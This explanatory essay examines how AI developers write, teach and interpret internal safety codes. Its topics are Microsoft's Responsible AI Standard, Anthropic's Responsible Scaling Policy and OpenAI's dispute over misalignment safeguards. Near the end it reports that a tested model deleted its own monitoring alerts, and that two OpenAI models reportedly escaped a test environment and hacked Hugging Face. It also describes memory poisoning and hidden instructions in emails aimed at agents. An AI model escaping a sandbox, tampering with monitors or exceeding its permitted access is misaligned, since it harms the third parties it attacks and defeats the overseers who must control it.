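# Internal safety training and codes of conduct at AI developers

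## The codes AI developers write for their staff

An AI developer's staff code is any written norm for how its staff should build, test, release or report on AI systems. Some codes cover ordinary conduct at work, and others set out what must happen before the company sells a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. Companies write most of these codes themselves. They also teach the codes, interpret them when a case is unclear, and often judge whether they have followed them. This is called self-regulation, which means that a company, an industry or a profession writes and enforces its own norms.

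Many duties in the codes depend on how someone interprets a word like "significant" or "material". The person interpreting it usually works for the company and may have a product to ship.

### Three kinds of code

Development standards set out what engineers must do in the routine work of building a product. The second version of Microsoft's *Responsible AI Standard* (Microsoft, 2022) breaks six principles, including accountability and fairness, into goals and then into numbered requirements. In a blog post on the release, Microsoft (2022) said that the field already had plenty of high-level principles and that its teams needed something they could act on. The first goal under accountability concerns the impact assessment, a form on which a team records how a system may affect people, organisations and society. The team must fill it in while defining the product, and reviewers must approve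 it before development starts. The team must then update it at least once a year, and whenever someone adds an intended use or the product moves to a new release stage.

Microsoft has since rebuilt the document. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) says the new version has core requirements that apply to every model, platform or application, and scenario requirements that apply only in particular cases, such as AI agents (systems that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks) or emotionally sensitive conversation.

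Frontier safety frameworks cover fewer systems and graver harms. Such a framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and which safeguards it applies once a model reaches a set level of ability, called a capability threshold. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI's equivalent is the Preparedness Framework. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July 8, lists four thresholds. A model crosses one of them when it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. For such models, Anthropic commits to maintaining automated filters, limits on who may work without those filters, and a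 set of security controls.

Statements in the RSP bind Anthropic to different degrees. The company commits to publishing regular risk reports. It describes the goals in its safety roadmap as public targets and "not hard commitments". It also lists measures that the whole industry should take, but says it cannot promise to follow them on its own. Anyone who suspects a breach first has to work out which kind of statement is involved.

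Other developers have frameworks too. In December 2025, METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compared those of twelve companies. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists safeguards on release and some form of oversight in all twelve, capability thresholds in nine, and conditions for halting development in eight. Anthropic calls its framework voluntary, although California law now requires large developers to publish one and comply with it.

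Conduct and reporting policies cover how staff should behave and what they can do when they think something has gone wrong. Anthropic has a policy for noncompliance reports, which are formal statements by staff that the company may have broken its own safety policy, the RSP. The company began using a revised version internally in February 2026 and published it in March (Anthropic, 2026). The revision added reporting channels and a way to ask informally whether something might be a violation. For other concerns, Anthropic's page on its voluntary commitments lists an emergency alert system for harmful uses of its services and a forum where staff can suggest safety improvements.

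Developers also write documents for their models, which are easily confused with staff codes. Anthropic's constitution for Claude and OpenAI's Model Spec describe how a model should behave, including what it should refuse and whose instructions it should put first. A model that departs from such a document has been inadequately trained, whereas an engineer who departs from a staff code has failed in a duty to an employer. A document written for a model can also create duties for staff. Anthropic plans to keep logs of all its critical development work and have AI search them for, among other things, training data or processes "out of line with the public Constitution". Staff are then responsible for training the model in line with the constitution.

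### From draft to revision

Developers have to draft a norm, teach it, apply it to cases, check the results and eventually revise the wording. Specialists usually write the draft. Microsoft drew on more than 80 employees from over 30 teams in research, engineering, policy, security and product development to rebuild its standard. At Anthropic, changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy are proposed by the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying it out. The board approves the changes in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees outside the management who help choose the board. Staff then learn the norm from training courses and from colleagues assigned to help them.

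The product team is normally the first to apply a norm. At Microsoft, staff answer a few factual questions about a planned release, and software then directs them to the requirements that apply. Teams must take any "sensitive use", such as a system that ranks patients for access to healthcare, to the Office of Responsible AI, the central group that oversees these cases. More than 450 sensitive-use cases went to review between July 2025 and June 2026, alongside nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features.

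At Anthropic, in-house experts draft a periodic Risk Report covering all the company's models. A system card, by contrast, comes out with a particular model and describes its testing, risks and safeguards. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the Risk Report's assessment is good enough. The officer also makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation", in the words of the Responsible Scaling Policy, so this person's reading of the policy settles what staff must do.

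An outside reviewer can check whether a company took the steps it promised or whether it reached the right conclusions. About once a year, Anthropic commissions a third party to do the first kind of review, which leaves "substantive outcomes" aside. An outside review of the reasoning in a Risk Report is required only when the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and the public version omits information a reader would need to judge the risk, or when the Trust requests a review. Anthropic writes that it is working toward making such reviews a regular practice.

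The first version of Anthropic's RSP required new tests every three months. After a year, Anthropic reviewed its own record and found that the latest round had finished three days late. It judged the risk minimal, clarified how to count the interval, and lengthened it to six months, saying that the shorter interval led to rushed testing. The change may well have been right, but the company gave itself a longer deadline after missing one, and outsiders have only its own reasons to go on. By July 2026 the policy had reached its ninth version, the fifth of that year. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer currently propose each version's wording and approve the findings that staff make under it. People who know why a clause exists are well placed to fix it, but these two also hear about clauses that are merely inconvenient.

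### Rules and standards

A rule, such as "test every 90 days", fixes in advance what staff must do, while a standard, such as "test when risk rises materially", leaves the decision to someone's judgment. Louis Kaplow, an economist and legal scholar at Harvard, distinguishes the two by timing in his classic account of the choice between them, *Rules Versus Standards* (1992). Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, while a judge decides what a standard requires afterwards, when a case comes up. Kaplow treats a law's level of detail as a separate question, since a rule can be simple or complex, and so can the reasoning under a standard.

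Rules take more work to write than standards, because someone has to gather the facts and choose the number at the outset, but they take less work to use. Each person who faces a standard has to work out how it will be interpreted, and the judge has to work it out again. In an invented example, a numerical trigger for retesting takes experts 200 hours to draft and a loosely worded one takes 20, but a team needs one hour to apply the number and ten to argue over the loose wording. The number takes 180 more hours to write and saves nine hours per use, so it makes up the difference after 20 uses. A developer should probably write a rule for something it ships every week, but not for an event it expects to face only once. Kaplow argued that people's conduct is also more likely to reflect a rule, because they can find out more easily what it requires.

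Rules cover some cases they shouldn't and miss others that they should. A rule that requires retesting every 90 days makes a team retest a model that nobody has changed, but lets a model that improves sharply on day ten go without a retest until day 90.

Real staff codes mix rules and standards. Anthropic has to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, which is a rule. It also has to publish a separate analysis when it releases a model that it determines to be "significantly more capable" than those whose risks it has already analysed in public, which is a standard that the company applies to itself. Among the frameworks that METR compared, xAI's and Magic's rely heavily on numerical benchmarks, while Microsoft's uses qualitative thresholds, which the company defends as more flexible while the science is young. Microsoft's 2022 standard also combined the two forms. For many goals,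 each team had to turn head office's standard into a rule for itself by writing its own "Responsible Release Criteria", the measures and pass marks for its product. A team that does this before it sees any results cannot change the criteria to suit them, though it can still choose low pass marks.

Standards also give people a reason to behave strategically. Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser (2014) model a regulator that learns how costly compliance is from a firm's conduct. A large firm then has a reason to do less than it should now so that it faces a softer requirement later. Their model is about regulators and markets, but a product team might behave the same way toward its own safety office.

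Staff codes differ from the law Kaplow describes in who decides what a standard requires. In law, that is a judge who is not a party to the case. Inside a company, it may be the manager whose release depends on the answer, and if nobody questions the decision, no neutral person ever interprets the standard.

### Narrow readings and self-serving readings

A narrow reading applies a norm to fewer cases than its wording or purpose suggests. A self-serving reading is shaped by the reader's own interest, whether or not the reader notices. People tend to confuse the two because they often coincide, but either can occur alone. A safety engineer with nothing to gain may read a testing clause narrowly because testers are scarce and she wants them on a more dangerous model. The head of a testing team may read the same clause very broadly for a self-serving reason, which is that more tests mean a bigger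 budget.

An imaginary developer's code requires staff to repeat the full set of dangerous-capability tests, which takes three weeks, after any "material" gain in performance. At the last full tests, the developer's model solved 40% of 100 hard biology problems. The new version solves 52% of them.

Someone who reads the clause strictly notes that the model now solves 12 more problems in every 100, a 30% increase. She orders the tests because the clause is meant to catch danger early.

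A narrow reader with no stake in the release disagrees. "Material", he argues, must mean material to the danger, and the company's experts have put the danger point on these problems at 80%. He adds a statistical worry. With only 100 problems, each score has a standard error of about 5 percentage points and the difference between them one of about 7, if one treats the two runs as independent samples. A gain of 12 points is then about 1.7 standard errors, short of the 1.96 that statisticians usually ask for. He would wait for the next version. (With 400 problems the same gain would come to 3.4 standard errors. His statistical argument would collapse, and his argument from the danger point would stand.)

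The third reader has a launch in ten days. He concludes that the gain is not material and files a memo with the same two arguments, which he may sincerely believe. Unlike the narrow reader, whose answer would not change, he would quite possibly order the tests if the launch were moved back six months. Another sign of self-interest would be a launch announcement that described the new model as 30% better at biology. None of this is in the memo, so a colleague who has only the file can judge whether the reading is too narrow, but not whether it is self-serving.

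More exact wording would help up to a point. If the code required retesting after "a gain of 10 points or more since the last full tests", all three would have to retest. Without the words "since the last full tests", a team could release versions that score 44%, 48% and 52%, compare each with the one before, and never test any of them.

There are roughly four views on who should write and interpret such clauses. Some people would keep the codes inside the companies, where the staff know the systems best and can fix a bad clause within weeks. Sceptics of this approach expect a company with a product to release to interpret its rules in its own favour, however good its people are. Others want to make AI development a licensed profession, so that engineers answer to an outside body that can stop them practising. A fourth group would have legislatures and regulators write the rules and independent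 auditors check compliance.

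## The case for codes written and taught inside the company

People who want AI companies to write and teach their own safety codes usually begin with what the staff know. The engineers who build a model are often the first to see it misbehave, and they know which safeguards slow a product down and which ones a determined user can get round. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the size of AI's risks depends heavily on developers' choices, including which safeguards they put in place and how they test them. But he also holds the societies that govern AI partly responsible, and he proposes principles for legislation.

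### Knowledge and speed

Microsoft's work on AI agents is a good example of what insiders know. In an attack that security staff call memory poisoning, someone plants a false entry in an agent's memory of earlier sessions, which can change what the agent does long afterwards. Microsoft developed a method to check for this and related problems, such as an agent gaining wider permissions than anyone intended, and added it to its security procedures and its Responsible AI Standard. In 2025 the company also set up a program to advise teams on new abilities, such as memory and computer control, that no formal policy covers yet. The advice can later become a requirement. A legislative committee would probably have learned about memory poisoning later, from the same engineers.

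Insiders can also correct a bad definition quickly. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets a capability threshold for the automation of AI research. A model crosses it if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. The company also counts the threshold as crossed if AI progress speeds up dramatically, probably because of automation, and it takes "dramatically" to mean at least double the usual rate. Suppose developers ordinarily triple their computing power in a year and also find methods that make each unit of it go three times as far, for a ninefold gain. Doubling that rate would fit two such years into one, for a gain of 9 × 9, or 81 times.

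Even with that much detail, the wording left open whether the threshold covered a case in which AI tools speed up research while other causes slow it down, so that overall progress stays level. Anthropic revised the threshold in April 2026 and again fourteen weeks later, when it decided that this case does not count, because the two effects could go on cancelling each other out. It admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". A parliament that had enacted the April wording would have needed an amending law to settle the point. On the other hand, Anthropic is itself bound by the threshold, and its July revision ruled out a case in which the threshold might have applied.

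Dean Ball, an American writer on AI policy, argues that lawmakers cannot yet write good technical standards for AI. Anthropic's experience with biology tests gives his argument some support. The company's models now pass most of its quick tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk from a given model is low. But passing these tests is not strong evidence that the risk is high, either. Anthropic has supported a large laboratory trial to find out more, but such studies take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish. If lawmakers wrote a pass mark from the quick tests into a statute, it would not separate safe models from dangerous ones.

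If the experts inside the company cannot draw the line, though, their knowledge gives them too little advantage over lawmakers to support the argument. A law can also leave the technical standards to developers, requiring each to write its own and keep to them, as California's does. Ball's point is a good reason to let insiders draft the technical detail, but it doesn't settle who should check their work.

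Supporters can reply that lawmakers learn from company codes what to ask for. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, describes company frameworks as a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the European Union. Backers of the frameworks intended this from the start, reasoning that regulators would find it easier to require a safeguard that several developers had already adopted.

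Some companies are slow to replace their in-house codes. Microsoft published the second version of its Standard in 2022 and did not replace it until 2026. In 2023 it added requirements for generative AI, and in 2024 and 2025 it added guidance on subjects such as persistent memory and agents that operate a computer. Companies can fix a clause in weeks, but a full rewrite seems to take them about as long as a legislature takes to pass a law.

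### The policy as a forcing function

Anthropic also argues that a code can act as an "internal forcing function", making a company work harder on safety than it otherwise would. If the policy bars a model from launching until a certain safeguard exists, everyone who wants the launch has a reason to want the safeguard.

The company's main example is its defence against people seeking help with chemical or biological weapons. It screens users' requests and the model's answers with classifiers, programs trained to spot dangerous content. In a personal post of February 2026, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the adviser who led the rewriting of the policy says that researchers gave the classifiers priority largely because of it, but that inventing them was only part of the job. Engineers had to build them into the company's live systems, keep those systems fast and cheap, and update them whenever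 the classifiers changed. Other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless questions the classifiers had blocked, and decide which customers to exempt. The company also had to make sure that partners offering its models on other platforms ran the same checks.

These jobs belong to departments with different managers and priorities. The Responsible Scaling Officer tracked decisions that might weaken the defence and met regularly with people from many of the departments. The adviser thinks that without a shared written goal, only some people would have made the defence a priority, and it would have been weak because so many things had to go right.

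This is plausible because a modest improvement in each department can make a large difference to the overall result. Suppose six departments each have one job, with an independent 80% chance of finishing it on time. There is only a 26% chance that all six finish on time. If a common goal raises each department's chance to 97%, the chance that all six finish on time rises to 83%.

The adviser was well placed to see this, but he was judging a policy that had been his main work since January 2025. Even so, he is "pretty uncertain" that the defence was worth the energy it took. There is also no clean comparison with other developers. Some have built similar classifiers, but at least OpenAI and Google DeepMind also adopted frameworks like Anthropic's, so their conduct doesn't show what a company without one would have done.

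He considers the policy's effect on security more mixed. It led Anthropic to hire and build more for security, and to concentrate on protecting model weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model. Much of the effort went into limiting how fast data can leave the company's network, which would make such large files hard to steal. He thinks that was a reasonable bet, but worries that the company neglected many duller improvements that would have protected it against more kinds of attack.

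For the next level of safeguards, the policy produced little urgency. Staff thought this level required protection against government-backed hackers, and the adviser saw no way to achieve that within a couple of years without halting or nearly halting development. The options seemed to be ordinary, gradual improvement or long shots that would probably waste resources. A forcing function seems to work when the goal is hard but people believe they can reach it.

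Anthropic rebuilt its policy around that idea in February 2026, in the same revision that dropped its commitment to pause development. The goals in its safety roadmap are meant to be ambitious but achievable. One was to build, by January 1, 2027, an in-house method of finding ways around its chemical and biological weapons classifiers that did at least as well as all the outside hackers it pays to look for them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company met the goal on October 6, 2026, after comparing an automated system with the hackers' findings on its biological weapons classifiers between April and September. Anthropic chose the target, ran the comparison and graded the result, so the early finish may reflect a strong push or an easy target. It had written in advance that it was only moderately confident of success, which is some evidence that the target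 wasn't easy.

The adviser also defends loose wording. If a rigid commitment turns out to be wrong, safety staff have to comply with it instead of doing more useful work. Colleagues who think a requirement is unreasonable try to satisfy its wording while ignoring its purpose, and some of them turn against safety work altogether. He would rather aim for the most risk reduction per unit of "business pain", though he accepts that vague policies leave more room for motivated reasoning. Much of the disagreement is about how well anyone can predict which commitments will still make sense in two years. Someone who thinks people predict this badly will want flexible codes, unless they trust the company's judgment even less than its predictions.

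### How Microsoft drafts and teaches its Standard

Microsoft has published more about this work than most companies, and its *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* describes how it makes a new rule. The Office of Responsible AI chooses subjects by looking at new laws, product plans, incidents, and the findings of reviewers and internal red teams. It then drafts the policy with researchers, engineers and lawyers, while a separate engineering team builds the tools and writes the technical instructions. Product teams see the policy, tools and instructions before the rule takes effect.

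The group of more than 80 employees that redrafted the Standard worked in a similar way. Microsoft analysed over 100 enacted and proposed laws during the rewrite. The new version has a chapter on AI that Microsoft develops and, for the first time, one on AI that it buys from others and uses. It separates the rules for special cases from the requirements that always apply, so the company can change one set of special-case rules without changing the rest. One such set, the Sensitive Interactions Policy, covers systems that hold open-ended conversations and remember the user. Teams must use techniques that keep these systems from acting like a person and set limits that help users avoid emotional entanglement, with stronger protection for young people. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026), the company also applies some of its strictest measures to systems with the greatest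 cyber capabilities.

Drafting a rule inside the company lets the people who will have to follow it point out early if it won't work. It also gives product teams a chance to argue for a lighter rule before anyone outside has seen the draft.

Microsoft requires every employee to take Trust Code, its course on business conduct, which includes responsible AI as one of several topics. In 2026 it added learning paths for different roles. An engineer who builds agents and a salesperson who describes them to a hospital need to know different things, and a single course for everyone would have to leave most of them out.

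The most technical teaching is in workshops on threat modelling for AI agents, which drew more than 3,000 engineers over the year. In threat modelling, a team goes through a planned system step by step, asks what an attacker or a malfunction could do at each point, and chooses a safeguard. If an agent can read email and make payments, someone might send it a message with hidden instructions to transfer money, so the team might require a person to approve every payment. The engineers practise on the kind of problem they will meet in their own work, which is probably the best argument for teaching a code inside the company.

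Staff can also choose from optional resources. Microsoft offered more than 500 related to AI in 2025, from live classes to written guides, and in the first part of 2026 one internal program ran over 45 sessions on responsible AI.

Between courses, employees can turn to the responsible AI champions, colleagues in the product groups who help teams apply the Standard. Microsoft started the program in 2020. The champions work with a lead for each division, who reports progress to a corporate vice president. The vice presidents meet every quarter in a council led by the company's president and chief technology officer. Champions can offer product knowledge and help when a question comes up, which an annual course cannot, but they also belong to the groups that want to ship the products.

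Some of the teaching happens through software. When the European Union banned certain uses of AI, such as social scoring, from February 2025, Microsoft wrote questions to identify systems that might fall under the ban. It sent them to its engineering teams through an internal tool, and experts followed up on doubtful answers. The questions remain in the tool for teams starting new projects, so engineers see them even if they have forgotten the course. A regulator would find it hard to build its rules into a company's daily work in this way.

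### Training at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic

Google used to publish details of its training as well. According to its *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* (2021), more than 19,000 employees had taken courses on its AI Principles in the two years since training began. The principles were a public charter of seven objectives and four kinds of AI that Google said it would not build. One course taught the philosophy of technology ethics and how to weigh benefits against harms, and others explained the principles and how the company applied them. In 2021 Google added a course for new engineers and designers. It also released online puzzles that tested whether staff remembered the principles, and more than 6,000 people tried them in six months.

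Google trained a smaller group in more depth. It taught ethics and algorithmic fairness to more than 70 advisers in 40 offices, who then worked on real projects, such as looking for bias in a set of images. Another group of employees wrote hypothetical case studies. The company also piloted a two-day "Moral Imagination" workshop with 15 product teams.

Google's *Progress Report* (2026) has no figures on staff training and describes no courses for employees. It covers model testing, expert reviews before launch and product monitoring afterwards. A red team, which attacks the company's own systems to find weaknesses, completed over 350 exercises in 2025. Google may well still train its staff as much as before and have only stopped reporting it. The change may also reflect a different division of labour. If specialists and automated tests decide whether a product meets the policy, ordinary engineers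 have less need to know it in detail. But they still make hundreds of small choices before any specialist sees the product, and the 2026 report doesn't show how well Google prepares them for those choices.

The journalist Karen Hao reported in 2020 that OpenAI used its Charter, a short statement of its mission and principles, in judging its staff. Assessing people on a document gives them a strong reason to learn it, but also a reason to profess more agreement than they feel, and perhaps to keep quiet when they think the company is departing from it.

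Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy does not require the company to train staff in it. Anthropic relies more on sharing its decisions with them. All full-time employees receive its safety roadmap, and everyone with regular clearance receives its Risk Reports with few redactions. Until July 2026, the same people were due to receive the full reports. Anthropic changed this because it has grown and some of the material is highly sensitive, and it now promises the unredacted version to at least 200 employees. Staff who read a Risk Report learn how the company applied its policy to a real model, which most courses can't teach. They can also point out reasoning they think is weak, because Anthropic collects internal comments before approving a report.

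### What a completion rate measures

As of January 2025, 99% of Microsoft's employees had completed Trust Code, and the company gives the same figure for the latest edition. Getting nearly everyone to finish a compulsory course is an achievement for a company of Microsoft's size. But people can finish a course without learning much, and because Trust Code covers all business conduct, even those who learn a lot from it may not learn much about AI.

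At a hypothetical company with 1,000 employees, 990 finish a course on when to ask for a safety review. The number who can pick out the cases that need one rises from 600 to 620, an improvement of 2 percentage points. The completion rate is 99%, and it would be the same if the number had risen to 900.

The problem is worse for codes that depend on judgment. The three readers who disagreed about a "material" gain in performance, one of whom had a launch in ten days, could all have taken the same course and passed its quiz. They knew what the clause said but differed over what it required.

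Attendance figures need even more care. Seven of Microsoft's optional learning sessions on responsible AI had a total of 6,798 attendees in 2024, but someone who went to all seven would count seven times. People who choose to attend are also likely to care about the subject already. Google's puzzles came closer to measuring learning because they tested recall, but the published figure covers only how many people tried them, not how well they did. Even good scores would not have shown much, since an engineer can recite a principle and still fail to notice when it applies.

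A company could test what its staff learned from a course by giving them unfamiliar cases before it and again several months later, and comparing their answers with those of colleagues who had not yet taken it. It could also check whether people trained on the same code reach the same answer when they work separately. This second test may be more useful for a loosely worded standard, because wide disagreement would mean that the clause needs rewriting, however good the teaching is.

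### Who decides what a code means

Some cases will be unclear however well a company trains its people, and supporters of in-house codes want insiders to settle those too, partly because of the number of cases. Microsoft's Sensitive Uses team took about nine a week in the year to June 2026, and has handled over 1,900 since 2019. A case goes to the team if the system could affect someone's legal status or chances in life, cause serious physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. More than 30% of the recent cases involved agents or similar systems. Nearly 30% were products built for particular customers, who might not wait long for an answer. An outside body would need a large staff with access to confidential designs to keep up.

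These criteria leave a lot to judgment. A system that ranks job applicants clearly affects their chances in life, but a tool that rewrites their cover letters is harder to place. The team's decisions gradually settle what the criteria mean for the rest of the company. But nobody can tell from the number of reviews how often a review stopped or changed a product.

Google has described in more detail how it decided whether to sell AI that judges people's creditworthiness. In 2019 a review committee in its cloud business concluded that a product built with the data and technology of the time could disadvantage people by gender or race, in conflict with the principle on unfair bias. The committee reached the same conclusion in 2020. A second committee, made up of four senior executives who all had to agree, then turned down many proposals to build such systems for individual customers. Google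 eventually paused all custom work of this kind until it could reduce the risks. These decisions turned one principle into a fairly precise rule, much as court decisions build up case law.

The hardest cases went to a council of senior executives from across Google. In 2018 it backed a proposal not to offer general-purpose facial recognition to cloud customers, and it later approved a narrow tool that recognises celebrities. In 2021 it decided that research on large language models could continue cautiously but that none should launch without a full review. Google chose which of these decisions to publish, but they are evidence that insiders sometimes apply a principle strictly even when doing so loses the company business.

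Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff reviews the evidence on a model's dangerous capabilities and safeguards, and makes recommendations. The company's leadership then decides, and a committee of the board oversees the process. This lets the people who know the evidence best say what they think the framework requires.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer interprets the company's Responsible Scaling Policy and helps revise it. The officer also approves decisions on developing and releasing models, checks major contracts against the policy, makes sure there are enough resources to carry it out, and receives reports of possible breaches. In a legal system, several institutions would share these powers. Inside a company, combining them in one role can help, because a team unsure how a clause applies can get a quick answer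 from someone who knows why it is there.

Anthropic needed such an answer in 2025, when its staff disagreed about the stronger security its policy required once a model reached a certain level. According to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, some thought that even a technically skilled employee with authorised access should be unable to steal the model's weights, while others thought the standard did not go that far. On May 14 Anthropic amended the policy so that the standard did not cover sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that the weapons threat came mainly from large numbers of users getting round the safeguards, and that the few employees who might be able to steal a model added little to the risk. The argument is reasonable, and the amendment ended the confusion. It also gave the company the easier standard to meet, in the same month that it put those safeguards into effect.

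## The case that companies read their own rules in their favour

An amendment can be reasonable and also save the company trouble, and a single case seldom shows which mattered more. Critics of in-house codes therefore start with who makes the decisions. Gallagher does this in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies. She argues that the company that gains most from releasing a model also decides what "safe enough" means and whether the model has met that standard. She doesn't think the staff are negligent, but she expects even honest people in that position to produce lenient results, because a company that holds back a model loses ground to competitors that don't.

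Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, has made the same point by saying that AI companies shouldn't grade their own homework. In July 2024, in a passage that Gallagher quotes, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted that policies like Anthropic's "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient". Training a leading model costs billions of dollars, and they argue that the investors and computing firms who pay for it won't tolerate safety promises that reduce their returns. In their view, even a company founded to make AI safe would have to act like any other profit-maximising company or lose the means to compete.

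If funders are the problem, one would expect companies to openly drop their most burdensome promises. If the problem is that companies judge themselves, one would expect them to leave the text unchanged but keep deciding doubtful cases in their own favour.

How a company gets out of a duty therefore matters. Suppose a code requires safety tests before every release. A company that skips the tests and argues that a "preview" is not a release has read the code narrowly. If it skips them without pointing to any words that would allow it, it has ignored the code. If it deletes the clause before the release, it has rewritten the code and so hasn't broken it. Gallagher sorts her cases in much the same way but calls the first kind "evading", which assumes a motive that can't be inferred from the text alone.

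### The safeguards OpenAI left out

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes and runs software. It was the first release OpenAI treated as having "High" capability in cybersecurity. The company's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) reserves that level for models that remove the bottlenecks on large-scale hacking, for instance by carrying out entire attacks on reasonably well-defended targets.

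For High cyber capability, a table in the framework requires tight security, protection against misuse by customers, and safeguards "against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment". The worry is that a misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developers did not intend, might hack the company that built it.

OpenAI adopted the security and misuse measures but not the misalignment safeguards. In a note in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI said it had recently realised that its wording was "ambiguous" and could suggest that High cyber capability alone triggered these safeguards. It had meant High cyber capability "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, roughly the ability to carry out a long attack without human direction. OpenAI had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex could do this, so in its view the safeguards were not yet required.

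The phrase "in conjunction with" does appear in the table, but in the next column, which describes the risk. OpenAI had written there that a model with long-range autonomy might get past its monitoring, or past the sandbox (a sealed-off environment for running a model), and leave the company unable to track any other danger. OpenAI reads this passage as explaining what the safeguards are for, and concludes that a model without such autonomy gives them nothing to guard against. Its critics reply that the risk column only gives the reason for the rule, and that the rule itself is in the safeguards column, where OpenAI attached no such condition.

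One of those critics, Nathan Calvin, general counsel at the advocacy group Encode, wrote, "It doesn't look ambiguous to me" (Nolan, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, 2026). Adler and Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, came to the same conclusion.

The rest of the framework partly supports each side. In a separate table on abilities that OpenAI was still studying, the entry for long-range autonomy proposes a "misalignment" safeguards report for any model with High capability in any tracked area. Read alone, this would cover models with High capability in biology, but the main table has no misalignment safeguard for biology. The entry makes more sense if it applies only to models that also have long-range autonomy, which fits OpenAI's view that High capability and long-range autonomy belong together. But if the entry already covers autonomous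 models with High cyber capability, the misalignment clause in the cyber row adds very little on OpenAI's reading. Lawyers usually prefer an interpretation that gives every clause some effect, which favours the critics. OpenAI could answer that the autonomy entry is only a "potential response", and that the cyber row makes it a firm requirement.

At least one outsider had interpreted the table long before anyone had a stake in this model. When the framework came out in April 2025, Zach Stein-Perlman's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* listed misalignment safeguards among the things that High cyber capability triggers, but qualified this with "probably". His summary suggests that the critics' reading is the more natural one, though a careful reader could doubt it.

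OpenAI's framework allows a company to claim in a safeguards report that its model can't carry out tasks autonomously. OpenAI could have written a report that made this claim and explained how it had measured the ability. Instead, it treated the model's lack of autonomy as the reason it didn't owe a report, so it didn't have to prove that the model lacked autonomy.

Proof would have been difficult. OpenAI admitted that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench, a set of computing tasks. Its cyber tests gave mixed evidence. On simulated networks, the model completed 12 of 15 attack scenarios, compared with 8 for its predecessor, and OpenAI wrote that this suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". In one scenario, the model used a key it found in a log to get into the monitoring system and delete the alerts it had set off. Its task was to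 evade detection, so this wasn't disobedience, but the misalignment clause concerns this sort of skill. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model make progress on hard cyber problems over tens of hours.

On the other hand, GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of the multi-stage attacks in a benchmark run by Irregular, a security firm. OpenAI's definition of long-range autonomy is also demanding, since it requires a model to be able to complete something like a cyberattack without direction, including tricking people where necessary. GPT-5.3-Codex may well have fallen short of that.

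OpenAI's handling of uncertainty is harder to defend than its reading of "in conjunction with". It had no definitive evidence that the model had High cyber capability but couldn't rule it out, so it treated the model as High as a precaution. It also lacked definitive evidence about autonomy, but in that case it went ahead without the safeguards. If it had asked whether it could rule out autonomy, the dispute over the phrase might never have arisen, because an autonomous model with High cyber capability needs the safeguards on either reading.

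The lenient approach also spared OpenAI from having to improve its monitoring or limit its own engineers' use of the model. OpenAI had been monitoring its staff's use of such models for five months, but only after the fact. It acknowledged that such monitoring can't prevent harm and would not have been adequate for a safeguards report on internal use.

OpenAI stood by its decision, and a spokesperson told Nolan that the model had gone through the full testing and governance process. The spokesperson said that substitute tests and the judgment of internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, supported the finding on autonomy. The company was confident that it had complied with SB 53, the California law on safety frameworks that took effect in January 2026. The state attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation.

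The Midas Project argued that even if the wording was unclear, OpenAI should have fixed it before the release. This seems right, since the company noticed the problem in time to write a note about it for the system card and so presumably had time to change a sentence in the framework. Less than a year earlier, OpenAI had promised "clearer operational guidance" in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). The wording was ambiguous enough for someone to hold OpenAI's reading sincerely, but the company was more cautious about the capability whose safeguards were ready than about the one whose safeguards were not, which suggests self-interest.

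### After the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, broke out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, another AI company. They reportedly worked on their own for days. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has ...*, raised the February argument again with the people who had made it. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, asked "where are the safeguards now," given that these models clearly had long-range autonomy.

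After the attack, OpenAI could no longer give a lack of autonomy as its reason for leaving the safeguards out. The attack also resembled the danger OpenAI had described in the risk column, a capable model getting past its sandbox. It doesn't prove that OpenAI was wrong about GPT-5.3-Codex, which was an older and weaker model.

A new dispute then began over the next level up, "Critical". A model reaches this level in cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target given only a general goal. Under the framework, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has worked out adequate safeguards for such a model.

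Calvin and Johnston both thought the models appeared to have crossed the line. Johnston acknowledged some doubt, because the flaws used against Hugging Face might not cover all severity levels. That doubt affects only the first route. The second doesn't mention severity, and a dispute about it would be about whether the attack was novel and whether Hugging Face counts as a hardened target. An independent referee might also find these ambiguities difficult to resolve.

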